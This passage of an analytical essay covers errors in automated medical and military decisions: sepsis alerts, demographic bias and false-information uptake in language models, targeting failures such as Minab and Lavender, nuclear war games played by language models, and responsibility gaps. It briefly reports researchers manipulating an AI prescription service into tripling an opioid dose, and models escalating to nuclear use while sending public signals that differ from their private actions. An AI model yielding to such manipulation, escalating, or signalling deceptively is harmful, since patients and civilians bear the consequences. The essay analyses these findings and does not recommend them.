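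The COVID-19 pandemic is a clearer example of changing conditions. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's alerts in the three weeks before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The number of patients fell by 35%, but daily alerts rose by 43%. Michigan paused the alerts after nurses reported too many. The study didn't check how many of the extra alerts were wrong. Some may have been right, because hospitals had cancelled routine operations and the remaining patients were sicker on average.

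The Epic sepsis model performed worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. A test at one hospital is therefore weak evidence of how well the same software will work at another.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own past records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits in four health systems. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one.

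The new version still needs local checking. One health system had to set the alert threshold at 14 out of 100 to catch 60% of sepsis cases, while another had to set it at 37. Even then, between 74% and 87% of the patients flagged did not have sepsis. Staff can dismiss a false alert, but they get no alert to review when the system misses a case. As of August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the original.

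### Language models and patients' backgrounds

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, can process everything written about a patient, including details that should not affect treatment. Researchers test whether these details change a model's answers by giving it the same medical case repeatedly and changing only the description of the patient.

Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025) describes a study in which Mahmud Omar and colleagues tested nine models on 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 versions of the patient's background. Across more than 1.7 million recommendations, the models suggested advanced scans such as CT or MRI more often for high-income patients, and no further testing more often for low-income patients. Some models also recommended mental health assessments because of a patient's background, without a medical reason.

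*Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology* (Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in ten models tested on 100 invented stomach and bowel cases. The odds that a model would recommend a mental health assessment were 1.49 times as high for a low-income patient, and 1.63 times as high for a Black patient without housing, as for a patient whose background was not given. An odds ratio of 1.63 would, for example, raise a recommendation rate of 20% to about 29%. A language model wrote the cases, which is a weakness of the experiment, although two senior doctors reviewed them.

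Newer models aren't necessarily fairer. In *New Model, Old Risks?*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-5 was no fairer than the older GPT-4o and seemed worse on several measures. For several LGBTQIA+ labels, GPT-5 recommended mental health screening in every case, whereas GPT-4o had done so in 41% to 73% of cases for comparable groups. These figures are from 2025, so the exact rates may not hold for current models.

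Some differences of this kind are reasonable. A doctor may have good reason to ask about housing, since someone who sleeps outdoors may have nowhere to keep insulin cool. An unnecessary offer of mental health screening may do little harm, though it can insult the patient or distract from a physical illness. It is much harder to think of a medical reason for giving richer patients more scans for the same symptoms. If software ordered tests without a doctor's approval, this bias could delay the diagnosis of serious illness in poorer patients.

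Models can also cause harm by leaving out warnings. AuntMinnie's *AI chatbots aren't giving patients safety warnings for imaging exams* reports that models' medical answers included safety disclaimers significantly less often in 2025 than in 2022. The researchers worry that users will overestimate how reliable the answers are. Omitting a general reminder that a chatbot is not a doctor probably matters less than failing to mention that two drugs are dangerous together, because the general reminder is easy to ignore.

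### False information and manipulation

A language model may also treat a false statement in a patient's notes as true and elaborate on it. Researchers at Mount Sinai gave six models simulated cases containing invented diseases, test results or symptoms. Without safety measures, the models repeated or elaborated on the invented details in up to 83% of cases, according to Medical Economics (2025). In the later test by Omar and colleagues, GPT-5 did so in 65% of runs, but a single cautionary instruction reduced this to 7.67%.

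HealthLeaders' *Mount Sinai study reveals AI’s 47% error rate with fake docs' notes* (2026) describes tests in which errors in realistic discharge notes misled 20 models more easily than errors in social media conversations. This weakness is worrying in software that acts on medical records, because real records contain honest mistakes written in the same authoritative style. In November 2026, Mount Sinai also announced a study that found drug advertisements can influence which treatments AI recommends.

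Some people will mislead a system on purpose, so testers use *red-teaming*, which means attacking the system themselves to find its weaknesses first. In 2026, researchers manipulated an AI prescription service into tripling an opioid dose and labelling methamphetamine as safe, according to the emergency doctor Hashem Zikry in the Los Angeles Times.

In Utah's trial of Doctronic, regulators received an outside red-team report. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* acknowledges that the report found potential vulnerabilities but concludes that the trial's safeguards make harm to typical users much less likely. The trial excludes controlled drugs such as opioids, and separate blocks stop the software from dispensing them.

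This answer is reasonable for opioids, because getting a chatbot to write something dangerous is different from getting a pharmacy to supply it. It is less reassuring for the drugs that Doctronic can renew, since a patient who badly wants one could still hide a new symptom.

Renewals can also go wrong when everyone is honest. Alan Smith, who heads Utah's medical licensing board, told the Associated Press that the list of renewable drugs includes blood thinners, which can become dangerous if a patient has since developed a stomach ulcer. Several drugs, including one for irregular heartbeats, have come off the list because of safety concerns. Zach Boyd, the head of Utah's AI office, thinks the software has been too cautious so far, often passing uncontroversial cases to doctors.

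About three months into the trial, the office had received no reports of serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated the disagreements between its software and the supervising doctors as minor-to-moderate risk at worst. These results are encouraging, but they are weak evidence of how safe the software would be on its own, because practitioners were still authorising every renewal.

### One error across many patients

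A model that misjudges a certain kind of patient can repeat the error wherever it is used, while a doctor with the same flaw can harm only their own patients. Obermeyer and colleagues, who studied one risk-prediction tool, cite industry estimates that health systems and insurers apply tools like it to roughly 200 million people in the US each year.

Software that does the work of many doctors does not necessarily make more errors in total than they would. If 1,000 doctors each handle 1,000 prescription renewals a year and each wrongly approves 10, they make 10,000 errors together. Software that handled all one million renewals with the same 1% error rate would also make 10,000.

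Doctors and the software differ in which patients their errors harm. Doctors' errors would fall on many kinds of patients, since one doctor might forget to ask about ulcers while another overlooks a kidney test. The software might make most of its errors with a single group, such as people on blood thinners who have recently developed an ulcer. A patient in that group could seek a second opinion at another clinic and get the same wrong answer because that clinic uses the same software. A sudden change in conditions could also affect many places at once, as happened with the sepsis alerts during the pandemic.

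A biased rule can also spread across the whole medical profession without AI, because doctors learn from the same textbooks and follow the same guidelines. *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making* reports that Black patients with lung disease disproportionately went undiagnosed. To try to correct this, a panel appointed by the American Thoracic Society decided in 2023 to stop considering race.

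A shared model is also easier to fix than the habits of 1,000 doctors. Michigan could pause its sepsis alerts with one decision, and a manufacturer that corrects a model's target can improve it for every hospital that installs the update. Institutional oversight is therefore more valuable when a model is widely used, because a single audit can prevent a great many errors and the lack of one is more dangerous.

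### Human error and missing doctors

Evidence that software makes harmful decisions doesn't show that doctors would make better ones. Obermeyer and colleagues cite a substantial literature on how doctors perceive Black patients differently, including perceptions of those patients' pain tolerance. They also describe a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to Black or White doctors. Those who saw a Black doctor took up significantly more recommended preventive care.

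Doctors also miss sepsis. In their 2021 test, Wong and colleagues found that even the weak first version of Epic's model identified 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time. In the 2026 study, when the second version correctly identified a case, it typically did so 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians showed signs of recognising it, depending on the health system. The study did not measure whether these earlier alerts saved lives.

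The language-model experiments show that a patient's background changes what models recommend, but they don't show that it affects models more than doctors. Researchers would have to give doctors the same cases, with the same changes of background, to find out. Doctronic's own scientists report that its diagnoses matched those of doctors in 80% of 500 consultations. But agreement with a doctor doesn't prove that either was right, and diagnosis is a different task from renewing a prescription.

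Some patients also have no doctor. Zikry describes people who run out of essential medicines and cannot get refills, and a urinary infection that spread to the kidneys because treatment came too late. Zikry argues that most Americans who turn to medical AI are choosing between it and no care. For these patients, software that sometimes makes mistakes could still be an improvement, even if no doctor approves each decision.

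Zikry works for a company that provides care using AI and so has an interest in this conclusion, but the shortage of doctors is real. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has heard anecdotes about benefits such as round-the-clock service and support for several languages, but three months into the trial it had no robust evidence that the software helps.

The access argument also isn't an argument against oversight in general. Zikry wants independent evidence of safety and effectiveness before any such system goes into use, mandatory security testing, and a clear way to hold someone accountable when a patient is harmed. Software could meet all of these requirements and still renew a prescription at night when no doctor is available.

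Testing is especially important for the patients this argument is meant to help. People who rarely see a doctor have short medical records and low past medical costs, which a badly designed model can treat as signs of good health. Software could therefore reach patients whom doctors don't and still underestimate how ill they are.

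## How weapons and targeting systems strike the wrong people

An army can kill the wrong people with a weapon that works correctly if a person or a machine has chosen the wrong target. But some killing in war is lawful, so a high death toll doesn't by itself show that a machine made a mistake. Investigators have to find out where the choice of target went wrong, because the remedy depends on the cause. Software that mistakes a jet for a missile needs a different fix from an outdated database, and neither fix would prevent deaths that a commander knowingly accepted.

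### From detection to strike

Militaries call the steps from finding a target to attacking it the "kill chain". In the US, these steps have traditionally involved intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers, commanders and launch crews, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Software can now do much of this work, but someone or something still has to detect an object, classify it, judge whether attacking it would be worth the expected civilian harm, and carry out the strike.

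A loitering munition searching farmland for tanks may miss one if a net breaks up its outline, detect one that isn't there if a shadow has the right shape, or classify a combine harvester as a tank. The enemy can encourage these errors by covering real tanks and putting out decoys. Poor training data can also cause them. If the developers trained the software on pictures taken in summer, it may confuse tanks with farm vehicles under snow. The same kind of distribution shift makes medical models fail at new hospitals.

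Under the proportionality rule in the laws of war, even an attack on a real tank is unlawful if the attacker expects it to harm civilians excessively in relation to the military advantage. A camera can help to count the people near the tank, but no sensor can measure the military advantage of destroying it, which depends on the commander's plans, or how many deaths would be excessive. Software can apply a limit set in advance, but whoever set it made that judgement without knowing about this particular tank.

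Israel's military, the IDF, points out in a reply to the Guardian that commanders assess proportionality by the information they have before a strike, not by its results. A lawful attack can therefore kill civilians even when no one has made an error.

A strike can also hit the wrong people even if every earlier step was correct, because people move. A family may stop beside a targeted tank after the last reconnaissance photograph is taken. A munition with its own camera could in principle detect them and abort the strike, while a missile that flies to fixed coordinates could not.

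### Friendly aircraft and the Patriot

The Patriot is an American air defence system that tracks objects by radar, classifies them with software and fires interceptor missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* reports that the first, on 23 March, was a British Tornado, and both crew members died. About a week and a half later, a Patriot missile killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18.

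Investigators agree that the system misclassified the Tornado. It mistook the jet for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, according to a UK Ministry of Defence report described by FlightGlobal (2004). The Tornado carried equipment that should have identified it as friendly, but the ministry suspected that the equipment had lost power while still appearing to the crew to work.

The software's share of the blame is harder to determine. The ministry also named the rules of engagement, the firing doctrine and the crew's training as key factors. The battery was in "autonomous mode", meaning that it was working without its communications equipment, which had not yet arrived, but its operators still took part in the shootdown. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* argues that automation and its speed were probably enough to cause the tragedy,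 though other systems might have prevented it if they had worked. CNAS (2017), a Washington think tank, attributes both shootdowns to a complex mix of human and machine failures.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that the Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and that the army had trained crews to trust the software. Both suited defense against a heavy missile attack, but over 30 days the batteries faced only nine enemy ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights.

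The Patriots engaged all nine missiles and almost certainly destroyed at least eight. They also shot down two friendly aircraft, or one for every 20,500 flights. Although that rate is low, the two aircraft made up almost a fifth of the eleven targets. When nearly everything in the sky is friendly, even very rare errors can account for a large share of the targets.

The board recommended giving operators more control, repairing the friend-or-foe system and setting up safe corridors for returning aircraft. The friend-or-foe system had performed poorly in many training exercises before the war, so its weakness was known, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

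People also misidentify targets when software plays little part. In a third incident in the same war, a US pilot fired on a Patriot battery, believing it was an enemy missile site. Aircraft are still mistaken for missiles, too. In December 2024, a US Navy ship shot down an American jet over the Red Sea that had been mistaken for a Houthi missile, according to New Lines Magazine's *A friendly fire incident in Kuwait points to the peril of AI*. Both crew members survived.

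### Camouflage and drones in Ukraine

The evidence about autonomous attacks in Ukraine is much less complete, and even Russia's V2U drone is only a probable example. Ihor Matviyuk directs Aero Center, a Ukrainian company that builds and operates semi-autonomous drones. In Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026), he says that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. This is his estimate and not the result of a controlled test, but he has a commercial reason to make the technology sound better than that.

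If developers make targeting software accept a partial outline under branches, it will find more hidden tanks, but it will also mistake more tractors and ambulances under branches for tanks. A stricter target profile protects the tractors and ambulances but leaves more tanks to shell the army's own soldiers, so commanders will be under pressure to loosen it. Better camouflage worsens this trade-off between missing tanks and hitting the wrong vehicles, and the enemy decides how much camouflage to use.

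Neither Matviyuk's estimate nor the reports on the V2U measure how often autonomous drones hit civilians. That could be hard to determine even at the site of a strike. If a drone loses its radio link and then explodes, nobody may have seen its last pictures, and investigators may not be able to tell from the wreckage whether the software chose the wrong target or a pilot aimed badly.

### Old data and the school in Minab

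On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the town of Minab. The Los Angeles Times reports more than 150 deaths, including at least 123 children, while Military Times cites UN and Iranian officials for a total of at least 168. As of September 2026, the US had not publicly accepted responsibility. The Pentagon had not released its investigation either, so most of what the public knows about it comes from officials who spoke anonymously.

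The school building had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. Between 2013 and 2016 a fence went up between the two, and the school gained public entrances, a painted sports field and blue and pink walls, according to Just Security. The Defense Intelligence Agency still labelled it as part of the military site. The officials said that a US analyst had noticed changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database.

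Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons learned from the Minab school strike* explains that officers are supposed to check old target information against newer imagery. They apparently didn't do this properly in the rush at the start of the war. The US hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and its planners used Palantir's Maven Smart System to prepare target lists in minutes, a task that had once taken hours. Maven combines more than 150 kinds of data and can suggest targets and weapons.

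No reporting establishes that an AI system independently decided to attack the school, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. Many people nevertheless blamed AI when the strike first became news. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that former officials think human analysts missed changes in the satellite images. Albergotti adds that AI could have helped, since even an internet search might have turned up the school.

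Accounts also differ on what the language model inside Maven did. Military Times says that Anthropic's Claude helped rank targets and drafted legal justifications for strikes. Albergotti says that it scanned and summarised documents, and that such models could not yet make targeting decisions.

Under the later account from the Pentagon's investigation, the software may still be partly at fault. Some officers at US Central Command relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag outdated information, although it is unclear why they expected this. Palantir replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. It has since added a feature that rechecks the intelligence behind each target, and a person familiar with the work says the feature has already caught some anomalies.

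The Pentagon had also dismantled most of the teams that assess danger to civilians. Central Command's team had shrunk from 10 people to one, and no one from these teams reviewed the site. Such a review was not mandatory, and it might not have caught the mistake. A UN fact-finding mission nevertheless concluded that the US had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target.

Most likely, people left a false label in a database and Maven helped other people act on it very quickly. Minab is therefore evidence that a chain of analysts, lawyers and commanders can approve a terrible mistake when each assumes that someone else, or the software, has checked the data. It is poor evidence that autonomous decisions are dangerous, because people remained responsible for approving the targets.

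### Lavender and the definition of a target

A database can also be wrong about people. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) cites six Israeli intelligence officers on Lavender, a program that the army reportedly used in Gaza. The officers said that it learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. At its peak it marked about 37,000 people as possible targets.

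About two weeks into the war, the officers said, staff manually checked several hundred of the program's selections and found about 90% of them correct. The army then let officers adopt the program's lists without examining the evidence behind each name. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that the person was male. That check could catch a woman marked by mistake, but not a policeman mistaken for a militant. Common errors reportedly involved men who shared a militant's name or had been given a militant's old phone.

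The 90% figure may also overstate the program's accuracy. The staff who checked the sample looked at whether people were affiliated with Hamas, a broader category than people an army may lawfully attack. A source who worked with the developers said the training data labelled some civil defence workers as Hamas operatives. If the staff used an equally loose definition, they would have counted some civilians as correct identifications. Officers also lowered the score needed for an attack on days when they ran out of targets, so an error rate measured earlier might no longer have applied.

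Even perfect identification would not have protected the people nearby. The officers said the army often bombed suspected militants at home and, for a time, permitted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. NZ Herald quotes a former IDF legal adviser as saying that in 2014 the acceptable ratio was one civilian for a high-level militant.

Suppose that 10 such strikes each kill the intended man and 10 civilians around him, and that one of the 10 men is not a militant. The strikes kill 101 civilians. The identification error causes 11 of those deaths, those of the wrongly marked man and the 10 people around him. The other 90 civilians die because commanders chose to accept civilian deaths, and a more accurate program would not have saved them.

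The IDF rejects much of this account. It says it uses no AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is one, and that the system in question is only a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also says that analysts must independently verify every target, that commanders assess the expected civilian harm of each strike individually, and that it has no policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

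Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) finds the two accounts at least partly consistent. In both, software helps produce possible targets and a person is supposed to verify them. The accounts differ mainly on how much verification took place. In a 2023 lecture obtained by +972 Magazine, an Israeli intelligence commander described software that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. This is harder to reconcile with the denial that any system predicts who is a militant, though the lecture doesn't show how officers used the software later that year.

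Outsiders probably can't resolve the dispute without the army's records. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, judges that the army used AI tools more for speed than for accuracy. If the officers are right, Lavender was formally decision support, because a person approved each strike, but it worked much like an autonomous system for any man it marked by mistake.

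### Error rates and the number of strikes

A fast targeting system can make fewer errors per strike than people and still cause more wrongful strikes. Suppose analysts approve 10 targets a day and get 10% of them wrong, so one strike a day hits the wrong target. The army then adopts software that produces 200 targets a day with an error rate of 5%. If the army attacks all of them, 10 strikes a day hit the wrong target. To reduce this to one, the software would need an error rate of 0.5%.

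If an army carries out 1,000 strikes either way, the software is better because it hits 50 wrong targets instead of 100. Whether it reduces the total number of wrong targets hit depends largely on whether its speed and low cost lead the army to attack more often. More strikes could also shorten a war, which might save civilians in the long run.

There is some evidence that automated targeting leads armies to strike less important targets. In the +972 investigation, an officer said that "because of the system, the targets never end", and others described constant pressure to find more. The Israeli army also reportedly saved its expensive guided bombs for important people and used cheaper unguided ones on junior militants. When a strike takes a week of an analyst's time and a scarce missile, commanders have a reason to reserve it for targets that matter. That reason is much weaker when the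 analysis is quick and the weapon is cheap.

As an army works down the list, its targets also tend to include a larger share of civilians. In a hypothetical town of 100,000 people, 1,000 are fighters. With a strict threshold, software marks 600 of the fighters and 0.1% of the 99,000 civilians, which is 99 people. About 14% of those marked are civilians.

The army then lowers the threshold, and the software now marks 800 fighters and 990 civilians. Although it still correctly clears 99% of civilians, they make up 55% of the people on the list and 82% of the names added by the lower threshold. As with the Patriots, the innocent far outnumber the real targets, so a small error rate among them produces a large share of wrong targets.

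An accuracy figure means little unless readers know what it is a percentage of. An army could truthfully say that its software clears 99% of civilians even if most of the people it marks as targets are civilians. Auditors would also need to know the threshold and the number of strikes, and would have to repeat the test whenever either changed much.

### Escalation between systems

A wrongful strike can also widen a war if the other side takes it for a deliberate attack. The danger may be greater when both sides rely on automated systems, because one system could respond to the other's mistake before anyone recognizes it. Researchers have little direct evidence of this, so they have turned to war games in which language models play national leaders or advise them.

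*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes an early example from 2024. Rivera and colleagues had five models run simulated countries, while another model generated the consequences of their actions. All five escalated at first, and most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear options, although peaceful actions were more common.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran a more elaborate version with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models played 21 games as the leaders of rival nuclear powers. On each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

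In 95% of the games, both sides made nuclear threats or displays. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons, or went further, in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. GPT-5.2 rarely used nuclear weapons in open-ended games but used them in every game with a time limit.

Payne's simulation also included accidents, in which the program occasionally replaced a model's chosen action with a more aggressive one and notified only that model. Full nuclear war broke out three times. Two of these cases resulted from accidents after GPT-5.2 had chosen an extreme step just short of full nuclear war, and in the third, Gemini chose it deliberately. The accidents are perhaps the closest the game comes to a misclassified aircraft, since the opponent sees an attack with no indication that it was unintended.

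A larger study points to more restraint. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 151 expert-written scenarios, varying the country and the wording. Each model answered every version five times, for about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, the models recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of answers, though they recommended nuclear threats in 8% to 22%, depending on the model.

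Part of the gap between the two studies comes from how they count. Payne counts games in which a model used nuclear weapons at least once, and a game can last 40 turns. A model with an independent 2% chance of using them on each turn would do so at least once in about a third of 20-turn games. The rest of the gap probably comes from the studies' design. Payne's models played to win a contest where losing could end their state, whereas Jensen and colleagues asked for a single recommendation from a short list.

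This sensitivity to design is a good reason not to treat either study as a forecast. Jensen and colleagues collected no answers from human experts, so their results don't show whether the models are more aggressive than people. They cite an earlier US–China war game in which models could be more aggressive than national security experts. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), which also studies models in simulated conflicts, explicitly avoids claiming that they behave as human leaders or states would. The models in both nuclear studies are also older than the best ones now available.

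The inconsistency Jensen and colleagues found may be more useful to know about than the escalation rates. When a model was asked the same crisis question five times, all five answers agreed only 43% of the time, and for 24% of the questions a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will keep control over the use of nuclear weapons, but their advisers could still consult a model. An adviser who asked only once could not tell whether asking again would produce the opposite advice.

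## Whether a person must be answerable for each death or injury

Even when armies and hospitals make their systems more accurate, some errors remain. When a machine kills or injures someone by mistake, the victim's family may want a person to explain what happened, take the blame and perhaps face punishment. According to the argument from responsibility, autonomous decisions are unacceptable if nobody can fairly be held answerable in this way, however rare the errors are.

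### Machines that their makers cannot predict

People usually blame a machine's operator or manufacturer for the harm it does. A nurse who sets an infusion pump to ten times the right dose is at fault, but if the pump delivers ten times the dose the nurse set, the manufacturer probably is. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) argues that machines which learn from experience are different, because their manufacturers and operators cannot, even in principle, predict what the machines will do, so it would be unfair to hold either responsible. Society must then either give up such machines, an option the paper dismisses as unrealistic, or live with harms for which nobody is responsible.

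This is more convincing for some learning machines than for others. A munition that kept learning in flight could behave in ways that no test had covered. Even Wood, who thinks people can generally control autonomous weapons, says armies probably shouldn't use that kind.

But developers can also finish training a model before release and test the exact version that people will use. They won't know which patients it will harm, but they may know that it wrongly renews about one prescription in 10,000. Similarly, a company that sells a drug with a rare side effect can't name the victims in advance, but it still has to warn doctors and watch for the reaction.

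### Sparrow's argument against autonomous weapons

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, turns the responsibility gap into an objection to autonomous weapons. Sparrow imagines an uncrewed aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have clearly signalled that they want to surrender. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, but it is unclear whom to charge when the aircraft chose the target itself. The argument is:

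1. A war is just only if someone can justly answer for the deaths that occur in it.
2. Nobody can justly answer for deaths that an autonomous weapon causes.
3. Therefore, using autonomous weapons is wrong.

Sparrow defends the second premise by ruling out each candidate for responsibility. The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon would sometimes attack the wrong people. The commander ordered the mission but not the specific attack, and the choice to attack belongs less to the commander as the weapon chooses more freely. Punishing the machine would be pointless because it cannot suffer. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls the resulting worry the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection.

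It is hard to excuse both the commander and the machine. If the weapon made a real choice, as a soldier would, the commander has an excuse, but the weapon may then deserve blame as a soldier would. If the weapon is only a mechanism, the commander used it to kill, just as another commander might use a missile. *Robots and respect*, a later paper by Sparrow, discusses a different objection, that autonomous weapons fail to respect the enemy's humanity. It accepts a similar point, that the strongest form of this objection works only if the robot itself does the killing, though Sparrow still thinks there are sufficient grounds for a ban.

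Sparrow could reply that a machine might be too independent for anyone to control but not sophisticated enough to blame. The same is true of dogs, and people still assign responsibility for what dogs do. If an owner releases a dangerous dog in a playground, the owner is to blame even though the dog picks which child to bite.

### Blame for the decision to launch

The same reasoning applies to a commander who knowingly launches an unpredictable weapon. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argues that commanders who don't choose each of an autonomous weapon's targets still have enough control over whether it does harm to be responsible for that harm. Wood makes the point with simpler weapons. Someone who fires a gun blindly into the air can't control where the bullets land, but does control the gun and is using it negligently. A soldier who throws a grenade into a building may kill a civilian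 without intending to, but is answerable for having taken that risk.

This reply assumes that the commander understands the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, doubt that this will always be true. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, on what a general would have to consider before launching an autonomous drone, including its range and explosive power, whether civilians may be present, whether it can comply with the law in that place, whether staff could deactivate it quickly and whether the enemy could take over its software. A general with dozens of other decisions to make may not manage all this, even if official procedures require it.

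A responsibility gap can arise even if everyone means well, because the people who understand a weapon's limits may not be the ones who take responsibility for its use. In a case that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe, the programmers know exactly what the weapon can't do, but assume that commanders will take responsibility for using it properly. The commanders accept that responsibility, but overestimate the weapon because they were poorly trained.

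The people who organised the training would often be to blame. When an accident has many causes, several people can share the responsibility. A pilot who checks an aircraft before take-off still relies on engineers and inspectors, and if one of them hid a fault, the blame passes to that person. But blame can be spread so widely that nobody really answers for anything. Operators took part when the Patriot battery shot down the British Tornado, and investigators still spread the blame over several causes, so the problem can arise even with people in the loop.

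People can also accept responsibility in advance. A manager who decides an important matter by tossing a coin can't blame the coin for the result. Similarly, an officer could agree to answer for whatever a munition does within a certain area over the next hour. This seems fair if the officer knows roughly how often the munition makes mistakes and is free to refuse, but it would be unfair to make the officer sign without seeing the test results.

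### Whether every death needs someone to blame

Sparrow's first premise is also open to question. Ordinary weapons sometimes malfunction even when everyone has been careful. If a flaw that no inspection could have found snaps a bomb's tail fin, and the bomb falls on a house, perhaps nobody is to blame. Few people would say that this alone makes the war unjust.

The premise is more plausible if it means that armies must not adopt a way of fighting that routinely leaves nobody responsible. Even then, it can conflict with saving lives. Suppose one weapon wrongly kills 10 civilians in a campaign and someone is to blame for each death, while another wrongly kills two and nobody is to blame. Choosing the first weapon so that someone can be blamed would mean eight more wrongful deaths, and it would be strange to give the victims' families that reason.

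Several philosophers have therefore asked how much responsibility gaps matter. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that autonomous systems don't necessarily create a gap and that a gap isn't necessarily a problem. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, lists Daniel Tigard among those who deny that technology creates such gaps, and cites Peter Königs in the debate over whether they are bad in themselves. John Danaher argues that some gaps are welcome because handing a tragic choice to a machine can spare a person from making it. For example, a doctor with one donor organ and two equally suitable patients might be glad not to have to choose who dies.

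Danaher's point seems right for some tragic choices, but it doesn't cover most errors in medicine or war. Renewing a blood thinner for a patient with a bleeding ulcer is simply a mistake, and refusing to renew it isn't a tragic choice that anyone needs to be spared. The comparison of the two weapons also leaves out a practical benefit of responsibility. People who expect to answer for a system have a reason to test it properly, so an army's error rate might rise if it stopped holding anyone responsible. But this is a reason to give responsibility to the people who can prevent errors, who may not be the people closest to each decision.

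### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, which they call tracking and tracing. They adapt both from a theory of when people are responsible for their own actions.

*Tracking* means that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If the presence of children is a reason not to attack, the system must detect children when, and only when, they are present, and change its behaviour accordingly. Good test results don't guarantee this. In one experiment, an image classifier seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies, but it was detecting the snow in the background of most of the wolf photographs, so it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

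*Tracing* means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands both what it can do and what effects it may have, and that others may rightly blame them for those effects. The same person must meet both requirements, so the programmers and commanders who each had half of the necessary understanding would fail this condition.

Neither condition requires a person at the moment of decision. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but is responsible because of the earlier choice to drink. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven likewise say that a person can control an outcome from a distance, in both time and space. They also say engineers can achieve tracking by changing the surroundings, for example by giving self-driving cars separate lanes if the cars can't deal safely with cyclists.

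In the prescription example, tracking requires the software to stop a renewal when a good doctor would have a reason to stop it. Under its agreement with Utah, Doctronic's program asks about new side effects, medical events and other drugs, and passes the case to a doctor if pharmacy records show a different dose. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that, after five months, the program had recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and in 9% of those the reviewing doctor wanted more information first, such as a laboratory result. So in about 6% of all cases, the program would have renewed a prescription when a doctor would have waited. Not all of these renewals would have been harmful, but tracking was incomplete in these cases.

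Tracing depends on the doctors who supervise the program. The doctor who wrote the original prescription may not know about the renewal, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), so that doctor can't be the responsible person. A doctor at Doctronic could be, if that doctor knows which cases the program handles badly and has the power to stop it. The program logs each decision, which would help investigators find out what went wrong but wouldn't make anyone responsible for it.

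Tracking would require that a loitering munition spare a surrendering tank crew, or not be sent where a surrender is likely. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think the robots of 2018 couldn't satisfy this condition on an unpredictable battlefield, although future ones might. Wood objects that no law requires a weapon itself to respond to moral reasons. Part of this dispute is about what counts as the "system". If it includes the officers who choose the time and place of an attack, they can supply some of the judgement the munition lacks, but not for an event nobody foresaw, such as a surrender after the radio link has failed.

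Philosophers also disagree about whose reasons a system must track to be under meaningful human control. On Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, a weapon that can't obey the laws of war may still be under such control if a commander knowingly uses it for an unlawful attack, because it does what the commander wants and the commander is plainly guilty. Veluwenkamp argues that a system should instead track good reasons, whether or not they motivate its user. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account is enough to identify who is to blame, but only Veluwenkamp's would give the commander's victims any protection.

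### When reasons do not settle the choice

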